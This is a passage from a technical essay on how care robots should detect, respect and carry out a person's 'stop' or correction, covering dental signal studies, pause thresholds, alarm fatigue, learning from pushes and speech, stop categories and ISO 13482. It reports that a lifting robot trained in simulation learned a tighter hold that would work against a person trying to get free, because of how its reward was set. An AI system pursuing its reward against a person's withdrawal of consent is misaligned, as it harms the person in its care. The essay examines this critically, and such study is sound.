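Dentistry is a useful comparison because patients accept some pain, cannot easily talk and cannot see what is happening. Dentists often agree on a stop signal with them, usually a raised hand. With a form from the University of Sheffield, the patient and dentist record the signal they have chosen and both sign. The form includes a warning that the dentist may need to finish a key step before stopping, and an agreement that the dentist will tell the patient roughly how much longer it will take.

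In *A videotaped intervention to enhance child control and reduce anxiety* (2003), Weinstein, Raadal and colleagues showed some of 101 children a two-minute video in which a dentist explained how an injection would feel and suggested raising a hand as a signal. The others watched a video of Disneyland. Fear of injections fell significantly only among those who saw the dentist, and the most fearful children benefited most. The explanation may have helped as much as the signal. The researchers measured fear just before and after the video, so the result is more about offering a signal than using one.

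A raised hand sends one message, usually "stop". In *Effects of Continuous Patient Information in the Dental Environment*, Thrash, Marr and Box (1982) instead had patients press buttons connected to lights, which showed the dentist how comfortable they were throughout the treatment. While the dentist scraped deposits off their teeth, patients who could send this information reported less discomfort than those who could not. During polishing, what reduced reported discomfort was the belief that the information had an effect.

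As in the feeding trials, people may feel in control when they are not. They might report less discomfort when they have a button to press, even if the robot ignores it, as long as they believe it works.

Rotevatn, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a handheld communication tool for children and youths during dental procedures*, tested a modern version called Grasp with 121 patients aged 6 to 25 in Norway. About half held a soft device that measured their grip five times a second. A light squeeze signaled manageable discomfort and produced a small wave on a tablet and slow music. Harder squeezes made the wave bigger and the music faster, and the hardest set off an alarm to signal that the patient needed a pause. The researchers set the levels for each patient beforehand and told dentists to adjust the treatment when they noticed discomfort and to pause at the alarm.

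Grasp distinguishes "this hurts, but I can manage" from "I need a break", whereas a pain detector would treat them as the same message. Patients who used it rated speaking up about 0.6 points easier on a ten-point scale, before adjusting for other factors. Rotevatn and colleagues also report effects of 2.1 to 2.5 points on their three questions, but these come from a statistical model in which the benefit shrinks as the patient's initial confidence rises. For speaking up, the model implies a gain of about 1.7 points for a patient who began at 3 out of 10, and almost none for one who began at 9.

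The study did not measure pain or anxiety. The researchers enrolled the comparison group first, and the dentists may have become more attentive over time because they knew the study was about communication. The study also excluded people with moderate or severe intellectual disability, for whom a squeeze might be either easier than speech or too hard to learn.

All these signals depend on the dentist noticing them. Dental Fear Central's *Technology and Gadgets* points out that a dentist looking through magnifying lenses may miss a slight hand movement. The Dental Button avoided this by giving the patient direct control of the drill, but according to Dental Fear Central it sold poorly and seems to have disappeared from the market. A robot could similarly give the person direct hand control of its motors.

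### When a possible sign of discomfort should cause a pause

Automated signals are uncertain, so the designer has to decide how much evidence justifies a pause. Standard decision theory gives a rule for this. Let p be the probability that the person does not want the contact, c the loss from a needless pause, and m the loss from a missed stop.

If the robot pauses, it makes a mistake only when the person was content, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × m. Pausing is better when p × m is larger than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

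p > c / (c + m)

Suppose a missed stop is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, so c is 1 and m is 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, and the robot should pause even when it estimates a 97% chance that the person is content.

The rule assumes that a pause prevents all the harm of a missed stop, which is too optimistic when signals are slow. If half the harm has already happened when the robot pauses, the pause can prevent only 25 of the harm, and the threshold rises to about 4%. When pausing is itself dangerous, as in the middle of a lift, c is much larger, so the threshold is higher too.

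Nobody has measured c and m for personal care, and 50 is only an illustration. The person receiving care should have the most say in the ratio. A man who winces at every stroke may find pauses maddening, while a woman who has choked before may want the spoon to stop at the slightest sign of trouble. Neither preference should affect how the robot responds to a clear "stop", because that leaves too little doubt to need a calculation.

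### Eighteen alarms in a ten-minute meal

Suppose a feeding robot checks for discomfort every two seconds during a ten-minute meal, or 300 times. The person is uncomfortable during 1% of these checks, or three. The detector catches discomfort in 90% of the checks where it is present and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other checks.

| | Uncomfortable | Comfortable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2.7 | 14.9 | 17.6 |
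| No alarm | 0.3 | 282.1 | 282.4 |
| Total | 3 | 297 | 300 |

The robot would raise about three true alarms and 15 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms would be correct. Although the detector is good, comfortable moments so outnumber uncomfortable ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

If every moment of discomfort means unwanted contact, the robot should still pause at each alarm, because the 15% probability of discomfort is far above the 2% threshold. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 0.1%, and the robot should carry on. A robot with no detector would miss all three moments of discomfort, for a loss of 150. The detector reduces the loss to about 30, half from false alarms and half from missed moments.

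The same alarm does not justify ending the meal. If taking food away from someone who wants it is 20 times as bad as a brief pause, the alarm would have to be right at least 20/70, or 29%, of the time, and it is right only 15% of the time. If errors were spread evenly, a robot that ended the meal at every alarm would reach its first false alarm after about 40 seconds on average, so the person would hardly ever finish eating.

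If the robot pauses and asks the woman whether she has had enough, it can end the meal based on her answer instead of guessing from her face.

This question matters more because discomfort and unwanted contact are different. If the person accepts half of her discomfort, perhaps because her jaw always aches when she chews, only about 8% of alarms mark contact she does not want. That is still often enough to justify a pause. But the detector could completely miss a mouthful she refuses because she dislikes the taste.

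Current detectors would do worse than this hypothetical one. If the scores for painful and painless moments follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86, like the one from the physiotherapy recordings, means catching about 45% of painful moments at a 5% false-alarm rate. An AUROC of 0.66, the figure for generated old faces, means catching about 15%. About 8% of alarms would be correct in the first case and 3% in the second, which is still enough to justify a pause given the relative harms assumed here. Undetected discomfort is the greater worry, so the person needs another way to stop the robot, and nobody should treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the person is comfortable.

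### When there are too many alarms

So far, c has been the burden of one pause, but 18 pauses in ten minutes means about one every half minute. The first might delay the person by a few seconds. By the fifteenth, her food is cold and she may be answering "yes" without thinking, so asking gives the robot no information. A carer who keeps hearing the alarm may start to ignore it or turn the detector off. Engineers and clinicians call this alarm fatigue, and it raises c in the rule.

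If fatigue raises c from 1 to 5, the threshold becomes 5/55, or 9%, so the robot should still pause at an alarm that is right 15% of the time. Once c passes about 9, the robot should no longer pause. A designer could therefore use the rule to argue that a robot should ignore a bad detector. The arithmetic would be correct, but the robot would no longer respond to the person's discomfort.

Reducing false alarms would be better. If the detector gave a false alarm in 1% of comfortable moments instead of 5%, it would give about three false alarms per meal, and nearly half of all its alarms would be correct. Engineers could achieve part of this reduction by requiring two signals to agree, such as a grimace and a groan, but the robot would then miss people who suffer quietly.

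They could also make each pause less disruptive. The disabled diners whom Kashyap and colleagues interviewed preferred a beep or a coloured light to conversation. A robot that held the spoon still, showed a yellow light and waited for a nod would interrupt a meal much less than one that asked aloud if everything was all right.

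## Correction: changing how an act is done without ending it

When a robot washing someone pauses and asks what is wrong, the person will often say something like "not so hard" or "go round my elbow". She still wants the wash but wants it done differently, so she is correcting the robot rather than withdrawing consent. A correction also differs from a new command, such as "do my other arm now", which changes the task itself.

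Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make part of this distinction in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, which separates instructions about what a robot should do from instructions about how to do it. In their example, putting a carrot on a plate is the task, and grasping it by its green end is a way of doing the task. They needed no category for withdrawal of consent because the robot was handling an object that cannot refuse.

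Some messages are ambiguous. A person who says "Not my elbow" might mean that her elbow is sore today, or that she never agreed to have it touched. In both cases, the robot should leave the elbow alone and ask before going back to it.

### A push as a disturbance

People often correct a robot by pushing it, and most robot arms respond badly to this. The controller has a planned path and a rule for getting back to it. Near people, the commonest rule is impedance control, under which the arm behaves as if springs and dampers connected it to the path. In simplified form:

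force = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the damping. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and a woman holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path, the arm presses back with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram object. When she lets go, the arm returns to the path.

The spring makes the arm safer to push, but her push does not change its planned path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as treating the push as a disturbance. If the path crosses a bruise, she has to hold the cloth away from it on every stroke.

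### The tighter hold

A robot that lifts people has good reason to resist some disturbances. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning in simulation to train the AIREC humanoid to carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The real robot then replayed the resulting motion open loop to move a 15 kg mannequin. It completed the transfer with the wheelchair in either of two positions, although the same replay sometimes failed. Nothing the mannequin did could have changed the motion, except by upsetting the robot's balance, which would have triggered an automatic halt.

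The simulated robot ran closed loop, so Miller and colleagues could test how it coped with a person's spasms, tremors and other sudden movements. They simulated these with a force of 300 to 500 newtons, about the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms, which had a one-in-ten chance of hitting the simulated person's chest at each time step.

The robot trained with these forces held the person more tightly, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Its left hand wrapped over the person's left shoulder instead of resting on the middle of the back, its right hand moved much closer to the chest, and it drew the body towards its own torso.

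The reward explains why the hold tightened. The robot received most of the reward that guided transport only while its hands and forearms stayed close to chosen points on the person's body. A gate multiplied this part of the reward by a factor that fell from near 1 to near 0 as the distance grew, passing one half at 30 centimetres. Dropping the person ended the attempt. A push that opened a gap therefore reduced the robot's reward, and a tighter hold kept the gap closed.

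A man with spasms needs this, because his legs may jerk while he is in the air and he does not want the robot to drop him. But the same training is wrong for a woman who is trying to get free. Her escape would count as a failure, and the harder she struggled, the more a tight hold would help the robot succeed. The pushes in training were random and unrelated to what the person wanted, so they did not teach the robot to treat a push as an objection.

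Letting go in mid-air would be dangerous for her too, so the robot may have to hold both people securely for the first second or two. It can then carry on to the wheelchair with the person who had a spasm, but it should take the person who tried to get free to the nearest place where it can safely let go, which may be the bed she has just left.

Developers could train a robot to tell deliberate pushes from random jerks by simulating both and rewarding the robot for setting the person down when the push is deliberate. Because a spasm can look like a deliberate push, the robot would also need to listen to what the person says and, once she is safely supported, ask whether she meant to push.

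Miller and colleagues do not present AIREC as ready to lift people. Holding a 50 kg person would require about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's are rated at 220. They also note that a typical neural-network policy is not guaranteed to act safely when the situation changes slightly. They want touch sensing over the robot's whole body, and control that yields to the person and limits force. Touch sensing would show where the person was pushing, and a force limit would cap how tightly the robot could hold her, but neither would show what she meant by pushing.

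### A push as a message

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues observe in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. The push is therefore evidence about how the robot should do the task, and the robot can use it to change its plan.

In this method, the robot chooses a path by minimizing a weighted sum of the path's features, such as its length or the time it spends near a sore shoulder. The weights represent how much each feature matters to the person, which she knows and the robot has to estimate.

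When she pushes the arm, the robot first works out the path she seems to want. It bends a stretch of its planned path in the direction of the push, leaving the two ends where they were. It then compares the features of the two paths and adjusts the weights:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on the robot's path − feature on the corrected path)

Losey and colleagues write the rule for rewards, so their version has the opposite sign from the one used here. Suppose the weight on time near the shoulder is 0.2 and the robot's path spends three seconds there. The woman's push cuts this to one second. With a step size of 0.5, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.2.

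The robot then plans again with the new weight. Suppose a detour would cut the time spent near the shoulder by two seconds but add 1 to the other penalties. At the old weight, that reduction counted for only 0.4, so the robot went straight across. At the new weight, it counts for 2.4, so the robot takes the detour and keeps doing so on later strokes. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found that a robot that learned in this way needed fewer corrections than one that only bent its path at each push.

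The method has two drawbacks for personal care. First, a harder push bends the path further, which changes the weight more, so the robot may learn very little from a frail woman's push. Designers could scale the response to each person's strength, much as Rotevatn and colleagues set the grip levels for each dental patient beforehand. Second, bending a path changes where the arm goes, but according to both papers, preferences about timing would need a different approach. People often refuse care because the carer is working too fast, so "slower" is likely to be one of the most common corrections.

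### What the user studies found

Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup. The robot began with a mistaken goal, and they had to push it so that it kept the cup upright, carried it lower or steered clear of a laptop. Each person tried the learning robot and one that used impedance control alone. With the learning robot, they used less total force and pushed for less time, and the robot did the task better.

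| Average rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| It needed little correcting | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| It worked with me | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| I could predict its response | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The learning robot was no more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode". That would be more alarming if the robot were holding the person's arm. A care robot could reduce the surprise by briefly saying what it had changed, for example "staying off your shoulder".

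The participants were aged 18 to 34 and had technical backgrounds, and the robot was handling a cup, not their bodies. The researchers chose the goal and showed it to the participants in advance. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a preference they already have by pushing the robot. It is weaker evidence about someone who discovers what she wants only when the cloth hurts her.

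### Learning the wrong lesson

Pushes are imprecise. Someone who pushes a robot's hand down to lower a cup may also tilt the cup by accident, and the robot may learn that she wants it tilted. Losey and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the robot update only the feature that the push had changed most.

Twelve people compared this rule with one that updated every feature at once. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave a better final result. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle but learned the height less accurately. Participants felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-feature rule, though they did not push for less time or with less force. The rule suits someone who makes one correction at a time, but it could miss one of the two corrections in a push that meant "lighter, and further from my elbow".

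A worse problem arises when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that measures the distance to the table but not the angle of the mug. When someone pushes it to keep the mug upright, it treats the push as a correction to its distance from the table, learns a false preference and begins to swing back and forth. Similarly, a woman might push a washing robot away from her forearm because the cloth is cold. If the robot has no feature for temperature, it could learn to avoid her forearm.

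Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well it can explain each push. It compares her effort with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about. If she pushed much harder than that, she was probably trying to change something else. The robot learns less from a push it explains poorly, and nothing from one it is certain it cannot explain. In recorded corrections from 12 people, the estimate was higher when the robot knew about the relevant feature than when it didn't.

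The estimate can still be wrong even when the robot assigns it high confidence. Twelve people guided the arm along paths that kept a cup away from their bodies, and some of these paths also happened to avoid a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the body, so it treated those paths as strong evidence that people wanted to protect the laptop.

A robot that learns nothing from a push it cannot explain avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it also keeps washing the woman with a cold cloth. In personal care, such a push should make the robot pause, where that is safe, and ask what to change. Bobu and colleagues say that robots need better ways to ask for input and to show people what the robots have learned.

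### Spoken correction

Speech can express things that a push cannot, such as "the cloth is cold". It also suits people who can talk but cannot move their arms. Earlier systems showed it could work for some tasks. *No, to the Right* (2023) let people say things like "tilt down a little bit" while sharing control of a robot arm. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), spoken corrections helped a two-armed robot reach a 20% higher success rate on three long tasks. That system depended on a low-level policy that could already follow many commands.

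Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. These models build on models trained on language, so they might be expected to handle corrections well. Park and colleagues tested five of them in simulation on tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. After each failure, another AI model analyzed video of the attempt and wrote a correction. The robot then tried again under one of three conditions: with the correction, with a version that reversed its advice, or with no correction but a new random seed, which varies the robot's motion by chance.

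| Failures that the robot recovered from | Correction | Reversed correction | New seed, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 12.8% | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| Two models built to follow instructions better | 6.8% | 3.4% | 11.2% |
| All five, retrained with the original instructions | 5.9% | 3.8% | 13.1% |
| All five, retrained with step-by-step instructions | 12.1% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

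The last column makes the robots that received no correction look unfairly good, because the corrected attempts reused the seed that had already failed. The comparison with reversed corrections is fairer, and there good advice worked about as well as its opposite for the general models. The corrections were mostly sound, since 44 of the 50 that Park and colleagues checked matched what had gone wrong.

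They suspected the training data. A typical recording has one instruction throughout, such as "put the carrot on the plate", so a model can learn to use words only to identify the task. They therefore retrained the models with a separate description of each stage of the movement. The robot then moved in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for models without this training (chance would be 50%).

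The improvement was narrow. In a harder test, the robot was told which side to approach from because an invisible barrier blocked the other. Every successful attempt, including those by the retrained models, passed over the barrier. When told which end of a carrot to grasp, the retrained models did no better than chance. The new descriptions mostly covered directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects. A washing robot trained this way might follow "left a bit" but not "keep off the red patch".

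In *Spotter* (2026), robots that received advice after a failed grasp did only slightly better than robots that simply tried again. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) reports more success with simpler requests. Its system made the right initial selection in all eight trials and responded properly in six of eight when someone then asked for a change, such as a different size of tool.

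A designer can also apply corrections without relying on the model to understand language. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned each spoken-style correction into a direct adjustment to the robot's movement. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" became a direction, a size and a time window. "Slightly" meant 30% to 50% of the largest step the controller allowed, "more" meant 50% to 80%, and "much" meant 80% to 100%. The original policy ran unchanged outside the time window.

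After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 attempts. With one corrective sentence for each run of ten attempts, it succeeded in all 30, and did so in two separate conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30. Two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, stayed at 0 in 30. The method could fix how far or how hard the robot moved, but could not supply a missing plan or direct the robot to a different object. Errors of distance and force accounted for less than a quarter of the failing instructions in simulation.

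"Gentler" and "a bit lower" are corrections of that kind, so the approach could suit a washing robot well. But the researchers wrote the sentences themselves, after watching a failure, and spent 40 to 80 seconds on each. A woman whose arm is being washed needs the pressure to fall within a second and should not have to specify a time window. A robot could have a few common corrections built in, so that "gentler" immediately lowers the maximum force. Spoken stop commands must be handled even more reliably.

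Robots can learn to recover from mistakes without help from the person. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) tested a robot that made pour-over coffee. After failures at two steps with the filter, plain retries succeeded in 14 and 8 of 100 trials. Adding a component that used the robot's recent history raised these figures to 94 and 82. In the full system, a supervising AI model also diagnoses failures and writes corrections. These corrections are useful when a filter slips, but they are aimed at finishing the task, and the woman under the cloth may care more about how the cloth feels.

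### Different limits for different parts of the body

A robot that reaches across someone to wash her far arm may touch her stomach and shoulder on the way. If it reduces the pressure on her stomach, it may press harder on her shoulder. A request to be gentler therefore has to specify where as well as how much, and the robot needs information about which part of the body to protect first.

*PrioriTouch* gives each part of the body its own force limit. Each limit starts at 70% of a published pain limit, multiplied by a score for how willing people were to have a robot touch that part. If the pain limit for a part is 60 newtons and people chose that part half as often as the most popular one, its limit starts at 0.7 × 60 × 0.5 = 21 newtons.

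The person can then correct the limits in ordinary words. The system converts "my stomach hurts a bit" into a small decrease in the limit for the abdomen. In a separate test, 10 of 11 people preferred describing how they felt over naming a force in newtons.

After a correction, the robot moves away to a safe position. It then uses a computer model of the scene to test different orders of priority among the parts of the body and the task of following its path. Each objective can use only the freedom of movement left by those above it. The robot returns to the person once it has found an order that works, so the trial and error does not involve her body.

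Seven of eight people who tried the robot for bed bathing preferred it to a simpler one that prioritized the contact furthest over its limit. The test was small, but the design suits care in one respect, because the robot backs off first and works out the details afterwards.

The method handles refusal less well. Its feedback format allows only a body part and a small or large increase or decrease in force, so it cannot express "Don't touch my stomach." The robot also resumes when it finishes its rehearsal, whether or not the person has agreed. That is reasonable after "a bit lighter" if the pause is short, but not after a refusal. A care robot that used this method would have to check whether the person had withdrawn consent before it converted a remark into a force.

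### How long a correction should last

Suppose a woman says "not so hard" while a robot is washing her forearm. The robot could apply this to the current stroke, the rest of the wash or every wash from then on.

A correction should last longer than one stroke. Under impedance control, a push affects the arm only while the person is pushing, and *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that robots that share control with a person in the moment don't change their longer-term behaviour either. A person who has to repeat a correction at every stroke may give up asking, as Schreiber did.

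Keeping every correction forever is also a mistake. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that what people want can change "even day-to-day", and *PrioriTouch* lists posture, clothing and tiredness among the reasons. A correction made to protect a bruise is no longer needed once the bruise heals. Corrections can also do harm on occasions that don't need them. When Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction in all 50 attempts at a simulated task with a microwave, it rescued five of the nine attempts that had failed but spoiled eight of the 41 that had succeeded.

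Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply what it has learned to new tasks, and later studies have not settled the question. Applying a correction for the rest of the session seems the best default. The woman doesn't have to repeat herself, and the robot doesn't carry a mistaken lesson into the next day. At the end of the session, the robot can ask once whether she wants the same next time. Her answer may also reveal how long the correction should last, since "I've got a bruise" suggests a shorter period than "I never like being scrubbed."

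If she doesn't answer, a request for less force or less contact can carry over as a cautious starting point, but a request for more should lapse when the session ends. Starting tomorrow's wash too gently does little harm because she can ask for more pressure, while starting too hard could hurt her before she has a chance to speak.

It would be better to keep the woman's correction than to let it fade gradually, and to show her the setting in plain words so that she can change it. If the weight of 1.2 on her sore shoulder moved halfway back towards 0.2 each day, it would be 0.7 after one day and 0.45 after two. This would avoid a sudden change, but the robot would drift back towards her shoulder day by day for no reason she could see.

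Gentle settings can also accumulate. A robot that has learned to avoid a woman's shoulder, then her elbow, then her hip may leave much of her unwashed, even though nobody decided that it should. It should tell her and her carers which places it has been avoiding and for how long. Someone should examine her shoulder if she has kept the robot away from it for a month.

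## What a machine should do when it has to stop

A robot can usually carry on after a correction, but it has to stop if the person withdraws consent or it cannot tell what she means. It could freeze, hold her gently, let go, back away, or take the shortest path to a safe state. The right choice depends on what the robot is holding and where it is touching her.

### Spoon, sleeve, lift and razor

Freezing is the simplest stop to build, and it works well when the robot is moving near someone without touching them. When the robot is touching someone, freezing is often a bad choice and sometimes the worst one.

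If a woman says "stop" with a spoon in her mouth, the robot should draw the spoon back the way it came. Freezing would leave a rigid object between her teeth while she coughs or turns her head. If she has bitten down on the spoon, pulling could hurt her teeth, so the arm should hold it gently until she opens her mouth.

Holding gently means making the arm less stiff. At a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, an arm pushed 10 centimetres out of position presses back with only 2 newtons, about the weight of 200 grams. The motors must still support the arm's weight, or it will sag onto the person receiving care.

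If a robot has to stop while dressing a woman and a sleeve is half on, it should usually let go. If the gripper froze closed, the taut cloth would tie her arm to the machine. Once it opens, she can shake the sleeve off or leave it hanging. If a jumper is stuck over her face, letting go would leave her unable to see and perhaps struggling to breathe, so the robot should first clear her face by pulling the jumper up or down, whichever is quicker, and then release it.

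When a person withdraws consent in the middle of a lift, the robot can neither freeze nor let go, so it has to lower her onto a nearby support. Suppose she was being moved from her bed to a wheelchair, and the wheelchair is four seconds away and the bed five. Unless she is slipping, the robot should return her to the bed, because saving one second does not justify completing the transfer she has just refused. Bélanger-Hardy made a similar distinction for doctors.

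A robot that has to stop while shaving a man's throat should lift the razor straight off the skin, because a sideways movement could cut him, and then hold it well clear. Freezing would leave the blade resting on skin that moves whenever he swallows or speaks, and opening the gripper would drop the blade on him.

A robot has little time to work out how to stop safely after someone has said "stop". Throughout each movement, it should have a safe way to end that movement ready and update it as the person moves. It should not begin a movement without one. This would also give the manufacturer an answer to the legal question of whether stopping was feasible.

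### How engineers classify stops

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, explains how the arm moves in each category, and the company also lists the usual purpose of each. The last column of the table applies the categories to the razor.

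| Category | What the arm does | Usual purpose | With a razor on the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once; each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | Faults and exceeded safety limits | The blade may slide sideways |
| 1 | Brakes under control along its path, then loses power | Emergency stop | The blade continues its stroke briefly, then rests on the skin |
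| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps power to hold its position | Protective stop | The blade continues its stroke briefly, but the arm can then lift it off |

A person triggers an emergency stop on purpose, usually by hitting a red button. A protective stop normally starts automatically, for example when someone steps through a light beam around the machine. According to the OPC Foundation, an industry body, the 2011 standard for industrial robots required at least one protective stop that outside safety devices could trigger.

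A care recipient's "stop" fits neither type well. She says it on purpose, but there may be no emergency, and she is already inside the area that a light beam would guard. A category 2 stop is the best starting point because it leaves the power on, so the robot can still lift a blade, soften its arm or lower a person onto a bed.

Keeping the power on is risky if the fault is in the control system itself, since the next movement could be wrong too. A care robot therefore also needs a way to cut the power, and it has to be safe with the power off. Its brakes should hold a person it has lifted, and a carer should be able to open its grip by hand.

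### What ISO 13482 covers

The main safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), requires manufacturers to reduce risks to an acceptable level through safe design, protective measures and information for users. It has sections on stopping, restarting and limiting force, but does not cover robots that count as medical devices. According to the standard, no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published.

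ISO confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020, and a revision has been in progress for several years. ISO members voted on a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. In June 2026, it still listed that draft as awaiting approval, and the 2014 edition remained in force.

The 2024 draft has separate clauses on restart interlocks, which keep a machine from restarting by itself after a stop, and on moving a robot in an emergency. The emergency clause could matter a great deal to someone pinned to a bed by a robot arm that has lost power.

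The draft drops the 2014 clauses on robots that carry people and sets no new requirements for carrying them. Another ISO working draft, on safety rules common to many robots, also excludes transporting or lifting people. The maker of a robot that moves people from bed to chair may therefore have to rely on the rules for medical devices or hoists, even though lifting someone is the hardest act to stop safely.

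IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a broader criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, that the revision sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include performance requirements for safety functions and an example test of braking distance. But braking distance matters most for a robot that might run into a person, and measuring it is of little use for judging a robot that is already holding someone's arm.

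ISO standards are voluntary, but they can carry legal weight. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows the 2014 edition can be presumed to meet the machinery safety rules that edition covers.

Both editions deal mainly with people's safety, so a harmless wash that someone does not want may not count as a hazard. But the draft has a clause on mental stress, and a manufacturer could reasonably treat the fear of a machine that will not let go as a risk under that clause.

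### Why a humanoid cannot simply lose power

A robot on a broad wheeled base, like the one in the Marquis home, stays upright if its battery dies. A robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall, and if it is leaning over a bed, it can fall on the person lying there.

ISO is writing a separate standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482 had reached. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public and refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482.

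Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), which covers a talk by Melonee Wise of the robot maker Agility Robotics, notes that humanoid robots may become unstable if they lose power or control. According to The Robot Report, a study group of the engineering association IEEE has called for ways to measure stability and standards on how a balancing robot should respond to a fall. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), Sárosi reviewed 121 studies and found research on controllers that cope with falls and broken hardware, but also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

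A category 0 stop is dangerous when a humanoid is touching someone, because the robot can fall once it loses power. A category 1 stop carries the same danger unless the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power. It would have to put the person down, step back, and kneel or sit before switching off. That takes several seconds, and the robot cannot do it if the battery has already failed. For lifting people, a heavy wheeled base with brakes in the arm joints seems a better choice than legs, especially since care homes tend to have flat floors.

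### From a spoken "stop" to a still hand

Stop latency is the time from the person's signal to the end of the unwanted motion or contact. After a spoken "stop", the robot has to detect the word, recognise it, select a response and change its motion. Suppose these steps take 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, 1.2 in total. A robot hand moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 12 centimetres in that time, roughly from the middle of the person's forearm to the wrist. If a button stopped the hand in 0.1 seconds, it would travel 1 centimetre.

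The hand travels 12 centimetres if it moves at full speed until the last moment, but 10.5 centimetres if it slows evenly over the final 0.3 seconds. Better brakes would therefore help less than faster hearing and understanding, which take up two thirds of the delay.

The button's advantage depends on how close the woman's hand is to it. Stop latency is measured from her signal, so it leaves out the time she needs to give one. If she takes three seconds to reach the button, the robot's hand moves 30 centimetres in that time, and a shout would have stopped it sooner.

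Designers can cut the delay by having a small program listen only for "stop" and a few similar words, without waiting for the end of the sentence. It would sometimes react to "don't stop", but this would only cause a brief pause. The robot could also slow at any sudden loud voice while it works out the words. If it slowed from 10 to 2 centimetres per second after 0.3 seconds, it would travel less than 5 centimetres in the full 1.2 seconds.

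Stop latency also includes the time it takes to end contact. If a robot freezes with a cloth pressed against a sore, the unwanted contact continues until it lifts the cloth. When the robot is lifting the woman, she remains in its arms until it has lowered her onto the bed. No design can make lowering her instant, but the robot can say "putting you down" straight away so that she knows it heard her.

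### A second model that listens

Many robots that follow spoken instructions cannot process new ones properly while they act. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier systems often had to finish the current step before they could take in a new instruction. If someone says "stop" one second into a four-second step, waiting for the step to end adds three seconds to the delay.

VITA-E runs two copies of the same AI model, one that controls the robot and one that processes speech. When the user says "stop", the second copy produces a halt marker, which interrupts the first copy and triggers a command for the robot to halt. If the user asks a question instead, the second copy can answer while the first carries on with the task.

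When Liu and colleagues tested how the original model responded to emergency stop requests, none of its responses was correct. They then trained it on recordings of robot tasks with a user's "Stop!" inserted at random points, and its score rose to 100%.

In tests on a humanoid robot, with 30 trials of each kind of interruption, the full system correctly handled every emergency stop and every interruption of its speech. When someone gave it a new task partway through the old one, it switched in 93.3% of trials. In the rest, it misclassified the new instruction as conversation and replied without changing what it was doing.

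These results show that a robot can listen while it acts, but they are weak evidence for personal care. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. The robot also handled objects such as cans and toys, not people. Liu and colleagues call the halt instant, but they measured how often it worked, not how long it took. The average delay they report, 2.26 seconds over ten tests, is for spoken replies.

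If a robot relies on a large model to recognize when someone wants it to stop, a button or a simple word detector should also be able to stop it without going through the model. Liu and colleagues attribute the failed task switches to the model misunderstanding what people said, and a model could misunderstand an unusual way of saying "stop" too.

When VITA-E switches tasks, it first returns to its starting pose by reversing its recorded movements. This is a sensible way to take a spoon out of someone's mouth, but after a wiping stroke it would drag the cloth back over the sore skin that prompted the person's objection. Reversing could also go wrong if the person has moved since the original movements.

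### How a hugging robot lets go

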